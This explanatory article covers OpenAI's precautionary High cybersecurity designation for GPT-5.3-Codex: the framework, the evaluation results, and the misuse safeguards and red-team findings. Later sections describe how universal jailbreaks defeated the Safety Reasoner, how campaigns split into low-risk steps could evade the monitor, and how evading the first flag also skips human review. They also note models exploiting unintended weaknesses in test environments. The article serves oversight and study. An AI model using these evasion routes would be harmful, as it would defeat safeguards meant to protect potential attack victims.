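# OpenAI's decision to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High capability in cybersecurity (February 2026)

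## What OpenAI announced, and the rule it was applying

GPT-5.3-Codex is an AI model for software work that OpenAI released on 5 February 2026. It is agentic, meaning that it works through the many steps of a task on its own, reading files, running commands and checking the results, while the user can watch and redirect it. OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), called it the most capable agentic coding model to date. Anyone on a paid ChatGPT plan could use it at launch in the Codex app, on the command line, in a code editor or on the web. Developers could not yet build it into their own products through OpenAI's programming interface (the API), and OpenAI gave no date for when they could. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI had directly trained to find software vulnerabilities, the flaws that attackers use to break into systems.

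OpenAI published the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) with the model. A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model. In it, OpenAI wrote that this was the first launch it was treating as High capability in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it measures and what safeguards each level requires. OpenAI also wrote that it did "not have definitive evidence that this model reaches our High threshold", but it treated the model as High as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model was capable enough.

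OpenAI described its decision less carefully elsewhere on the same day. In the launch post, it called GPT-5.3-Codex the first model "we classify as High". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that this was "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", as Fortune (2026) reported. Either line could easily lead readers to think OpenAI had found the model to be High, which it had not. OpenAI also said in the launch post that it had no definitive evidence that the model could automate cyberattacks from end to end, but that is only one of two ways of reaching High. The disclaimer in the card covers the whole threshold, so the card is the better guide to what OpenAI decided.

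### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, version 2 of which (15 April 2025) was in force at the launch, covers three "Tracked Categories" of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability of a model to speed up AI research, including work on its own successors). OpenAI was treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High in biology and chemistry, as it had other recent models, and as High in cybersecurity for the first time. It judged that its tests ruled out High capability in self-improvement.

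The policy is meant to prevent "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Most cybercrime, such as phishing or a ransomware attack on a single firm, falls far below that threshold, and OpenAI leaves it to its other policies and protections. OpenAI adds a capability to its tracked list only if the route to severe harm is plausible and measurable, if the harm would be new compared with what people could do with the tools of about 2021, and if it would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

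Each category has two thresholds, High and Critical. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a summary OpenAI published with version 2, describes High capability as one that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability as one that could open unprecedented new pathways. A model at High needs security controls during development and sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. A model at Critical needs safeguards against the harm itself during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

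For cybersecurity, a model has High capability if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. OpenAI names two alternative routes:

- automating cyber operations from end to end against reasonably hardened targets, that is, carrying out a whole attack on a system with real defences
- automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities, that is, finding flaws that matter in practice and turning them into working attacks.

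Either is enough. Both are based on the idea that the supply of skilled labour limits the number of serious attacks today, so a model that can do the work would make more attacks possible, even if they were not new kinds of attack. OpenAI's worry at this level is that automation and volume could upset the present balance between attackers and defenders.

The framework does not explain "reasonably hardened" or "operationally relevant" further, and it gives no figure for how much of a bottleneck a model has to remove. Applying the definition therefore takes judgment, and much depends on which tests OpenAI chooses to stand in for it.

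The Critical threshold is much higher. To reach it, a model would have to find and develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws, of all severity levels, in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out novel attack strategies against hardened targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI's policy is to halt further development of such a model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In February, OpenAI did not suggest that GPT-5.3-Codex was near this level. Six months later, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out Critical capability in a later model, Astra.

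### From test scores to a decision

OpenAI first runs automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations, on every model the framework covers before deploying it. For each test, OpenAI sets in advance an "indicative threshold", a score at which the model may have reached the capability level being tested. The corresponding term in the GPT-5.3-Codex card is "canary thresholds". The tests are meant to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model, so OpenAI runs the model at its highest settings, with the best supporting software available, and in a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds. OpenAI still treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, since users may later find better ways to draw out its capabilities.

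OpenAI's staff compile the scores, with anything that affects how to interpret them, into a Capabilities Report. This goes to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. SAG weighs all the available evidence, including how sound the tests are. Under the framework, it can then find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive". A deep dive is slower and more expensive work, such as expert red-teaming (attempts by specialists to provoke dangerous behaviour) or evaluation by an outside body.

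This list does not include treating a model as High without finding that it is High. However, OpenAI introduced the list with the words "can include", so it is not exhaustive. Another passage also supports acting as a precaution, since it commits OpenAI to start work on safeguards if a model appears likely to cross a threshold, even without a formal determination. That passage covers only the start of preparations, and OpenAI extended it to a full precautionary designation in practice.

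OpenAI next writes a Safeguards Report, which sets out how severe harm could occur in the planned deployment, matches each possibility to particular safeguards, gives evidence that those safeguards work, and estimates the remaining risk. SAG can then recommend deployment if it is confident that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones or a more limited release. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI reported that SAG found the cybersecurity safeguards sufficient. The company published a summary of the Safeguards Report but withheld details it considered unsuitable for disclosure, such as information attackers could use.

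SAG makes recommendations, but the decision belongs to "OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. Leadership can accept or reject SAG's advice, accept any remaining risk, and decide without SAG's participation. It also appoints SAG's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. The board of directors' Safety and Security Committee sits above Leadership and can demand reports and review decisions. The board can reverse those decisions where necessary.

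The people who judge the evidence are thus employees of the company that wants to release the model, and the person who makes the final decision also chooses the advisers. Version 2 lets OpenAI bring in outside evaluators and independent experts if it decides that a deployment warrants them. It does not put a number on "sufficiently minimize". An outside critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, calls version 2's structure more sensible than version 1's, but objects that the sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, so the policy "isn't much of a commitment". The objection is fair as far as the wording goes, but the framework does provide for a sequence of documents, named responsibilities, and a public account of the results for major deployments, which outsiders can use to check what OpenAI did.

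### What High calls for in cybersecurity

Once a model is High in cybersecurity, OpenAI's framework calls for four things:

- **Security controls** that meet a High standard. These protect the model itself from theft and tampering, and include layered defences, strictly limited access, round-the-clock monitoring and regular audits.
- **Safeguards against misuse**, before external deployment. OpenAI can argue that malicious users cannot get the dangerous help out of the model, that monitoring will stop them before the harm grows too large, or that only trustworthy people have access. It can also combine these arguments.
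- **Safeguards against misalignment**, for large-scale internal deployment. Misalignment here means that the model causes harm on its own initiative, with no malicious user behind it, and the requirement concerns use inside OpenAI.
- **Contributions to cyberdefence**, in the form of better policies and tools for defenders.

This list is longer than the ones for High capability in the other two categories. OpenAI requires security controls and misuse safeguards for biology and chemistry, and only security controls for self-improvement. Cybersecurity is the only category where the table's High row lists misalignment safeguards, and whether that requirement applied to GPT-5.3-Codex became the main point of dispute after the launch. The fourth item is the loosest because OpenAI sets no amount or standard for its contributions to defence, so it is hard to see how the company could fail to meet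 it.

### A decision that OpenAI had forecast

OpenAI had signalled this decision in its previous two Codex cards. The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card*, published on 18 November 2025, described that model as very capable in cybersecurity but below High, and said OpenAI expected models to cross the threshold "in the near future". SAG had recommended against a High classification for that model. It also recommended harder tests and faster investment in safeguards, and asked OpenAI to consider whether to examine ways of causing cyber harm beyond the two routes in the framework.

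The evidence in November was mixed. In OpenAI's own capture-the-flag tests (hacking puzzles in which the solver must retrieve a hidden string), scores had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. But Irregular, an outside security firm that tested the new model for OpenAI, found its offensive skills similar to those of GPT-5 or slightly weaker. It solved none of Irregular's six hard challenges, while GPT-5 had solved one. OpenAI attributed much of the gain in its own tests to compaction, a technique that lets a model carry on with a task after its working memory fills up. The likeliest explanation for the different results is that Irregular had not made full use of it. If so, the episode supports OpenAI's view that a test result is a lower bound on a model's ability, because the model's measured performance depended on the software around it.

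OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), published on 10 December, cited the rise from 27% to 76%. OpenAI expected later models to continue that trend, so it was now planning "as though each new model could reach 'high' levels", a statement quoted the same day in Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

GPT-5.2-Codex followed eight days later. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) repeated the "not High" finding and the forecast almost word for word, but gave a narrower reason for the finding. In November OpenAI had reported that the November model fell short of its thresholds on both the hacking puzzles and a test of attacks against vulnerable web applications. In December it cited only consistency, which the web test measures. The new model still made occasional mistakes, and OpenAI held that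 even occasional mistakes, if they form a pattern, are incompatible with large-scale attacks. The new model also had higher averages on Irregular's tests, with 79% on simulated network attacks compared with 37% for the November model. The two figures do not measure quite the same thing, because Irregular had now left out its easy challenges and used compaction.

Altman gave the last notice on 23 January 2026, thirteen days before GPT-5.3-Codex was released. According to VOI's *OpenAI Prepares a Series of Codex Updates and Cyber Security Reinforcement*, he wrote in a post that OpenAI would launch a series of Codex products, and that it would reach the High level in cybersecurity "soon" and had been preparing for it.

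### The precedent of ChatGPT agent

OpenAI had made a similar decision in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks for its user, and treated it as High capability in biology and chemistry. In wording close to that of February 2026, the *ChatGPT agent system card* said that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm, but was taking a "precautionary approach". Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* noted that this was the first launch OpenAI had treated as High in that category. OpenAI placed the same system below High in cybersecurity.

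The grounds were somewhat different from those of 2026. OpenAI argued in July that its previous models had already been very close to High, and that ChatGPT agent was a small improvement on them. A series of such improvements could bring a model to High without any single launch clearly crossing the threshold. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had more definite evidence, since the model had passed every cybersecurity threshold set for it.

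OpenAI's later decisions in biology give some idea of how long such a precaution lasts. It treated GPT-5's main reasoning model as High in the same way, and then did the same for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex. In all three Codex cards, it still wrote that it was "treating" the model as High. The provisional status had become normal, and the safeguards stayed in place.

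## Why OpenAI treated the model as High without proof

OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because the company lacked its usual grounds for ruling that level out. Every earlier model had failed at least one of three cybersecurity tests, which gave OpenAI a reason to place it below High. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first to pass all three, although passing them did not prove that it was High.

### The canary-threshold argument

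The argument starts from past attacks. OpenAI analysed earlier incidents that had caused severe harm by either of the two routes in its definition of High: automating whole attacks, or automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws. It reported that every incident had demanded proficiency in three skills:

- discovering advanced exploits (ways of turning a software flaw into an attack) that matter in practice
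- automating an attack from start to finish in pursuit of a goal
- operating consistently, so that the attacker can scale up the damage or avoid discovery.

OpenAI then chose one test for each skill and set a canary threshold for each test. If a High model needs all three skills, failing any one test rules High out. Passing all three does not prove that a model is High, because the tests are easier than real attacks. OpenAI therefore called excelling on all three "necessary but not sufficient" for High, and chose to treat the remaining uncertainty as a reason for safeguards.

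The reasoning holds if its premises are true, but outsiders cannot easily check them. OpenAI did not name the incidents it analysed or say how many there were. It also had to assume that a model that fails a test lacks the skill being tested, although its own policy treats test results as a lower bound on what a model can do. But errors in these premises would mainly mean that OpenAI had cleared earlier models too readily, and would not weaken the case for taking precautions with GPT-5.3-Codex.

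More importantly, OpenAI's written account gives no figure for any of the three thresholds. Without the figures, nobody outside the company can confirm that OpenAI set the thresholds in advance or see by how much the model passed them.

### Professional capture-the-flag

OpenAI tests how well models find exploits using publicly available capture-the-flag puzzles that its in-house expert rated as professional level. The puzzles cover web applications, reverse engineering (working out how a program works without its source code), attacks on running programs, cryptography and a miscellaneous category. Each solution must chain at least two steps. The model works on a Linux machine with common hacking tools, and OpenAI runs it 16 times on each puzzle. The reported score, "pass@12", credits a model for solving a puzzle at least once in 12 attempts, so it reflects the model's best performance more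 than its reliability.

GPT-5.3-Codex matched GPT-5.2-Codex on this test. But in its launch post, OpenAI reported scores of 77.6% for the new model and 67.4% for GPT-5.2-Codex on "Cybersecurity Capture The Flag Challenges", and did not explain the discrepancy. OpenAI most likely used a different set of puzzles or a different scoring method for the launch post. The post's figure for GPT-5.2-Codex is lower than the 76% OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, yet in December OpenAI called GPT-5.2-Codex its strongest model so far on the professional puzzles. If the launch post counted success per attempt, for example, both results could be right, because the new model would solve much the same puzzles as the old one, but more often.

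These puzzles have pre-scripted solutions and test technical skills in isolation. They do not show whether a model can plan a campaign, deceive people or adapt to a defender.

### CVE-Bench

OpenAI uses CVE-Bench, a public benchmark of real flaws in open-source web applications, to test how consistently the model can find and exploit them. OpenAI's experts consider the flaws relatively straightforward, but consistency matters because errors mean an attack takes more resources and give defenders more chances to notice it. The model receives a general description of its task, but no description of the flaw and no source code, so it has to probe the application from outside. Because of infrastructure problems, OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 challenges. It ran each one three times and reported the average success rate per attempt.

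GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and GPT-5.2-Codex 87%, or about 92 and 89 successes over 102 attempts. If every attempt were independent and equally hard, the difference between the scores would have a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points, so chance could easily produce this gap. OpenAI was suitably cautious in describing the new model as "slightly" less prone to errors.

This small gap may still have changed OpenAI's decision. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High only because it was not consistent enough. If 87% was the score that fell short in December, and OpenAI did not move the threshold afterwards, the threshold is above 87% and no higher than 90%. GPT-5.3-Codex would have cleared it by three attempts at most, and a second run might have fallen short. That margin is a reasonable basis for a precaution, but it would be poor evidence that the model was High.

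The benchmark is also narrow. It covers only web applications, and OpenAI considers flaws in operating systems more relevant to serious attacks.

### The Cyber Range

OpenAI tests end-to-end attacks on its Cyber Range, a set of simulated networks it built. The model receives an abstract objective, such as obtaining a protected piece of information. It has to make a plan, find weaknesses of the kind that occur in real networks, and combine them to reach the objective. For this launch, OpenAI added four scenarios to the 11 it had used in December. A model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 trials.

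| Model | Passed, 11 older scenarios | Passed, 4 new scenarios | Total as OpenAI reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 9 | 0 | 9 of 15 (60%) |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 7 | not run | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 8 | 0 | 8 of 15 (53%) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 10 | 2 | 12 of 15 (80%) |

OpenAI called this "a clear step up from prior models". The size of the step depends on the comparison. GPT-5.3-Codex passed four more scenarios than GPT-5.2-Codex, but only three more than the older GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and two of those three were new. The 47% for GPT-5.2 Thinking is too low because it counts as failures four scenarios that OpenAI never ran on that model. The model passed seven of the 11 it attempted, or 64%. Scores from different system cards can't be compared. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 82% on the December set and 60% on the February set, although the model had not changed.

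OpenAI's text also contradicts its own table about a scenario called Leaked Token. According to the text, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was the only earlier model to solve it, but in the table GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fails and GPT-5.2-Codex passes. The totals are correct only if the table is right, and in December OpenAI had described GPT-5.2-Codex as the first model to solve the scenario. GPT-5.2-Codex had found a path OpenAI did not intend, and OpenAI closed that path before testing GPT-5.3-Codex, so the new model's failure on this scenario is not a sign that it had become worse.

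How the model solved some scenarios is more informative than the total. In one, it had to realise that a server was running a modified program, find a copy, work out how the program operated and attack the server. Earlier models had managed this only when OpenAI gave them key technical details, but GPT-5.3-Codex did it without them. In another, it had to keep control of a machine over an unreliable connection, which took a lot of waiting and trial and error. OpenAI wrote that no earlier model it had observed could do this reliably. In two scenarios, the model found unintended solutions through weaknesses in the test environment, which OpenAI then patched.

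The pass rule is generous, since a model that succeeded in only 5% of its trials would still have a 56% chance of passing a scenario. This suits a test of whether a model can ever carry out an attack, and an attacker who can easily retry may not mind a high failure rate. On a monitored network, however, failed attempts can give the attacker away. OpenAI acknowledged that most of its simulated networks lack the defences and monitoring of a hardened target, and that they contain less clutter than real ones, which makes the right path easier to find. GPT-5.3-Codex also failed the scenario that most directly required it to evade detection. The evidence is therefore weakest for the part of the High definition that mentions "reasonably hardened targets".

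### What outside testers found

Irregular, the security firm that had tested the earlier Codex models, also tested a near-final version of this one. It used short, self-contained tasks in three categories and measured success by whether the model retrieved a hidden flag. OpenAI published the results alongside those of two earlier models:

| Category | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
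|---|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 86% | 68% | 100% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 72% | 75% | 80% |
| Evasion of security controls | 53% | 52% | 53% |

GPT-5.2 Thinking, a general-purpose model, did at least as well as GPT-5.3-Codex in every category. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.3-Codex concluded that the new model was "materially similar" to both predecessors. The comparison is imperfect because Irregular ran GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's command-line tool and the other two in its own software. The set-up and choice of tasks can affect scores considerably. GPT-5.2-Codex, for example, had scored 79% on network attacks in December, 11 points higher than in February.

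Even if the models were similar, that would not show whether the precaution was justified. OpenAI had not treated either predecessor as High, so the similarity could mean that GPT-5.3-Codex did not need the designation or that the earlier models should have had it too.

Irregular's other test, CyScenarioBench, provides stronger evidence against the model being High. *CyScenarioBench* explains that conventional benchmarks were becoming too easy for the leading models, and that isolated tasks miss the uncertainty and interdependence of a real campaign. The test's scenarios therefore have several stages and require the model to choose between branches and recover from mistakes. GPT-5.3-Codex completed none of them. Irregular found that it often identified a plausible way in, but then lost track of its reasoning between stages or failed to adapt when an earlier assumption proved wrong. GPT-5.2-Codex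 had also completed none, which Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of that model attributes to sequencing techniques unreliably rather than lacking them.

This result is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's report that GPT-5.3-Codex made coherent progress through multi-step operations on the Cyber Range. It also matters for the canary argument, because OpenAI's premise was that severe harm by either route requires end-to-end automation. A complete failure on a good test of that skill therefore looks like a reason to rule High out. OpenAI published the result but did not explain why it gave it less weight than the Cyber Range.

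Irregular may not have let the model work for long enough, as it capped each run at 1,000 tool calls. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, also had early access to GPT-5.3-Codex and used it for much longer runs. According to OpenAI, CAISI saw the model keep making progress on difficult tasks and finding new results after more than 50 million tokens (the small units of text a model reads and writes) and tens of hours of analysis. CAISI's experts also used it to find previously unknown bugs in open and closed source software, which they planned to disclose responsibly.

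CAISI's work is the most direct evidence for the second route to High, because it involved real software. But OpenAI did not say how many bugs were found, how serious they were, or how much the experts contributed. Finding bugs is also only half of the route, which includes exploiting them.

Later research supports the view that short runs understate the model's abilities. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, used 291 tasks and ten professional security experts to estimate the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by the time a human expert would need. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that GPT-5.3-Codex reached 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million.

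Even with much larger budgets, GPT-5.3-Codex did not complete a whole attack on a simulated company network built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human 20 hours. AISI gave the model ten runs of up to 10 million tokens and five of up to 100 million. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the first model to finish was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps, so GPT-5.3-Codex averaged no more than that. The network had no active defenders, so the model's failure to finish is fairly strong evidence that it could not reliably automate whole attacks on hardened targets.

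It is less clear whether the model qualifies by the second route. Irregular described it as "effective in easing bottlenecks", especially in vulnerability research and exploitation when the task is clearly defined. But easing a bottleneck may not amount to removing it, and OpenAI's definition sets no measure for removal, so neither Irregular's results nor CAISI's can show whether the model meets it. Irregular called High "a conservative deployment posture" that canary thresholds may trigger. That accurately describes OpenAI's decision, although the framework defines High as a level of capability.

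### The same reasoning at the Critical level

OpenAI took the same precaution with later models. A month later, the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) introduced the first general-purpose model with protections for High capability in cybersecurity, based on those for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI then applied the same reasoning to the higher threshold, Critical. On 7 August 2026, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments, it announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

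Uncertainty had greater consequences at this level because it affected development as well as release. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and told reporters it would slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place.

After taking the precaution this time, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) that it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of developing exploits from known flaws. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. While working on these, Astra discovered and used two previously unreported flaws. OpenAI also had experts test the model against a hardened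 browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks.

These expert assessments were much closer to the definition of Critical than the February tests had been to the definition of High, because they used real, well-defended software. Outside testing had also moved toward real software. For GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model released before Astra, Irregular added a suite of tests on current commercial products with no planted flaws, described in *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.

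OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and stated in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold. OpenAI had moved from "cannot rule out" to a finding in 25 days. It kept the more cautious wording for GPT-5.3-Codex, which it still described in the September post on Astra as "the first model we treated as High capability in cybersecurity".

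## What the designation changed for users

Because OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High capability in cybersecurity, its framework required safeguards against misuse to be in place before release. Most subscribers would hardly notice them. The safeguards mainly affected security professionals, whose work resembles an attacker's, and ordinary developers whose work OpenAI's automated checks judged riskier than it was.

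In the system card, OpenAI wrote that the threat it had in mind was sustained campaigns by capable attackers, for purposes such as espionage, disruption or large-scale financial gain. The difficulty is that cybersecurity is dual use, meaning that the same knowledge serves defenders and attackers. A company testing its own defences needs many of the techniques a criminal would use against it. OpenAI therefore sorted requests into three classes:

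| Class | What it covers | Ordinary account | Identity-checked account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk dual use | Legitimate or educational work that could plausibly help an attacker | Full help | Full help |
| High-risk dual use | Complex exploitation techniques, vulnerability research by an AI agent, large-scale scanning, offensive tools aimed at hardened systems | Access by default, under monitoring; frequent use leads to an identity check | Continued access for authorised, defensive work, under monitoring |
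| Harmful actions | Working malware, theft of passwords or data, destruction, or chained attacks on other people's systems | Refusal, with possible penalties for the account | Refusal, with possible loss of trusted status |

The system card is inconsistent about the middle class, high-risk cybersecurity capabilities. OpenAI wrote that logged-in users had these capabilities by default, but also that the model would leave out information it considered high-risk and that a monitor would block such content. OpenAI most likely tolerated occasional high-risk requests and stepped in when an account made many of them, which would fit its rule that only frequent users of these capabilities had to prove who they were.

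### The path of a request

When a developer asks GPT-5.3-Codex to search a large server program for exploitable flaws, the first safeguard is the model's training. OpenAI trained it to help fully with low-risk requests, refuse harmful ones, and "safe-complete" high-risk dual-use requests, which means giving the most helpful answer it can without the high-risk part. In OpenAI's tests, the model followed this policy more often than GPT-5.2-Codex but slightly less often than GPT-5.2 Thinking. OpenAI weighed that small drop against better help with legitimate security work.

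Training can't resolve every case, because it is often hard to tell a request's purpose from its wording. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), published on launch day, gives the example of a user who asks the model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". The user may want to fix the code or to attack someone who runs it.

OpenAI therefore added a two-tier automated monitor, similar to the one it built for biology when it released ChatGPT agent. The first tier is a fast classifier that checks only whether content concerns cybersecurity. If it does, the content goes to the Safety Reasoner, a slower AI model that determines which of the three classes it belongs to and whether the user may see it. OpenAI set the first tier to catch at least 90% of cybersecurity content in a test resembling real traffic, so up to 10% could bypass the Safety Reasoner.

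When the monitor flags a request, OpenAI may reroute it from GPT-5.3-Codex to an older model, GPT-5.2. *Cyber Safety*, an OpenAI documentation page for Codex users, described GPT-5.2 as less capable in cybersecurity. That was true on OpenAI's own Cyber Range, but GPT-5.2 Thinking did at least as well as GPT-5.3-Codex on Irregular's short hacking tasks. Rerouting may therefore not be much of an obstacle to an attacker who needs help with one isolated step.

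OpenAI also records strikes against each account and tracks its risk over time. It analyzes flagged sessions automatically, and human experts review some of the high-risk ones for potential harm and the user's apparent intent. OpenAI can then warn the user, restrict access to advanced cyber capabilities, or suspend or ban the account. It did not publish the thresholds, which differ between products.

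At launch, OpenAI's checks for rerouting applied mainly to whole accounts. A developer whose account OpenAI had restricted could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by verifying their identity. OpenAI acknowledged that this would not suit everyone and planned to check individual requests instead in most cases.

### Trusted access, the API and credits for defenders

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber (TAC) programme lets identity-checked users keep using high-risk dual-use capabilities. Individuals could verify themselves online, and companies could request access for a whole team. Researchers who needed more permissive models could apply to a separate, invitation-only programme. A user on OpenAI's forum wrote in *Cannot use GPT-5.3-Codex on Codex Cloud* that the individual check involved a government ID and a selfie video.

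TAC covers work such as penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, taking malware apart to study it, and testing whether an attack can evade detection. Members are still monitored and can lose access if they often ask for harmful actions. *Trusted Access for Cyber*, a later OpenAI help page, allows them to test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test, and bars them from sharing or selling their access.

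An identity check shows who a user is, which is weak evidence of what they intend. OpenAI accepted that a malicious user might pass the vetting and that a banned one might return under a new identity. The check probably helps mainly by making misuse easier to trace and harder to repeat.

OpenAI had yet to open access through the API. Misuse is harder to attribute there because OpenAI's customer is often a company with many users, any of whom could have sent a suspicious request. To address this, OpenAI offered an optional safety identifier, a label that a company attaches to each end user's requests. OpenAI can then act against one person without cutting off the whole company.

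Access widened within days of the launch. On 9 February, Altman announced that the model was rolling out in the code editors Cursor and VS Code and on the code-hosting site GitHub, in a post quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* (2026). By late February, developers could also use it through Microsoft's AI platform, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's latest GPT-5.3-Codex and audio models now on Microsoft Foundry*.

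OpenAI also committed $10 million in API credits to cyberdefence through its Cybersecurity Grant Program, which had started in 2023 with $1 million. It wanted applicants with a record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. GPT-5.3-Codex was not yet on the API, so the credits could at first pay only for other models. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI launches Trusted Access for Cyber with major names*, reported the first named participants in TAC in April and gave the same figure for credits, probably restating the February commitment.

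In addition to credits for defenders, OpenAI offered Aardvark, its AI agent for security research, free to selected open-source projects. It also worked with maintainers to scan widely used code such as Next.js, a framework for building websites.

### How often the monitor was wrong

OpenAI tested the Safety Reasoner on deliberately difficult examples. Some were jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) that had evaded an earlier version of the monitor, and others were on the border between low-risk and high-risk dual use. Cybersecurity experts labelled each example by hand. OpenAI reported recall, the share of violating content that the monitor catches, and precision, the share of flagged content that violates the policy.

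| Content | Recall | Precision | Missed, per 1,000 violating items | False alarms, per 1,000 flagged items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% | 222 | 629 |
| Model answers | 88.8% | 24.1% | 112 | 759 |

On these examples, about three in four of the answers the monitor flagged were harmless, and it missed about one in nine violating answers. OpenAI had tuned it to catch as much dangerous content as possible and accepted that it would sometimes stop low-risk work.

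These rates do not apply to ordinary traffic. Most real requests are much easier to classify, which should reduce mistakes, but violating requests are also much rarer, which makes false alarms a larger share of the flags. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 100 of 100,000 requests violate the policy, and that the monitor catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would raise 999 false alarms, and only about 8% of its flags would be correct.

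A large number of false alarms could also delay reviewers in finding a real attacker, so OpenAI listed the monitor's limited precision among the remaining risks. A patient attacker might avoid flags by splitting a campaign into many small steps that each look low-risk. OpenAI called this danger "under-studied".

### What the red teams found

Before the launch, OpenAI had outside testers attack the Safety Reasoner in two campaigns. In the first, testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, methods that defeat the safeguards on all or most of a set of test requests. They made 21 submissions, of which six worked on all six test requests and another 14 worked on at least four. In the second, testers spent 2,151 hours looking for violating content that the Safety Reasoner failed to block. OpenAI's expert labellers confirmed 132 of their 279 reports as misses.

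These counts do not give a failure rate, because testers submit the attempts they think worked and leave out most of the others. The campaigns also used earlier models, starting with GPT-5.2 Thinking in December 2025 and ending with GPT-5.2-Codex in January 2026. OpenAI changed the Safety Reasoner's configuration several times during the campaigns. OpenAI thought GPT-5.3-Codex could change some results, but probably not by much.

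The UK's AISI also tested a model with the Safety Reasoner switched on. In about ten hours of manual work, AISI developed a universal jailbreak that succeeded on about 78% of the violating requests in a set OpenAI supplied. A request counted as a success if any of 200 attempts worked. In OpenAI's own campaign, testers spent about 229 hours per complete jailbreak. The two figures are based on different measures of success, but OpenAI noticed that more skilled groups needed less time.

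The allowance of 200 attempts makes AISI's result less alarming. If every request had been equally hard, a success rate of about 0.75% per attempt would have produced this result. An attacker might therefore fail many times for each success, and each failure would give OpenAI a chance to notice the account. But some requests were no doubt easier than others, so an attacker who picked those could have needed far fewer attempts.

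OpenAI judged that the jailbreaks did not justify delaying the launch and promised to fix the weaknesses. It considered the remaining risk small enough because new universal jailbreaks would be hard to find, users who found one would still face detection and enforcement, and its bug bounty (payments to people who report flaws) and rapid repairs would deal with any jailbreaks discovered publicly.

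Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, argued that if testers had found six complete jailbreaks, many more must exist. He struck out the "may" in OpenAI's statement that undiscovered universal jailbreaks "may still exist". He took AISI's success in ten hours as a sign that OpenAI was far behind in defending against more elaborate attacks. He thought OpenAI was relying on inconvenience and on highly skilled people not cooperating with attackers, though he granted that this had worked so far.

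Mowshowitz is very likely right that more jailbreaks existed, and OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. They disagree about how much the other safeguards could be expected to catch. OpenAI's second reason is weaker than it sounds, because the deeper review of a Codex session starts with a flag from the Safety Reasoner. A jailbreak that evades the Safety Reasoner can therefore also prevent that review. Failed attempts and outside intelligence about attackers may still expose the account, but the safeguards are less independent than a list of them suggests. The third reason covers only jailbreaks that somebody makes public, and a serious attacker would keep a working one private.

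### The misrouting of ordinary developers

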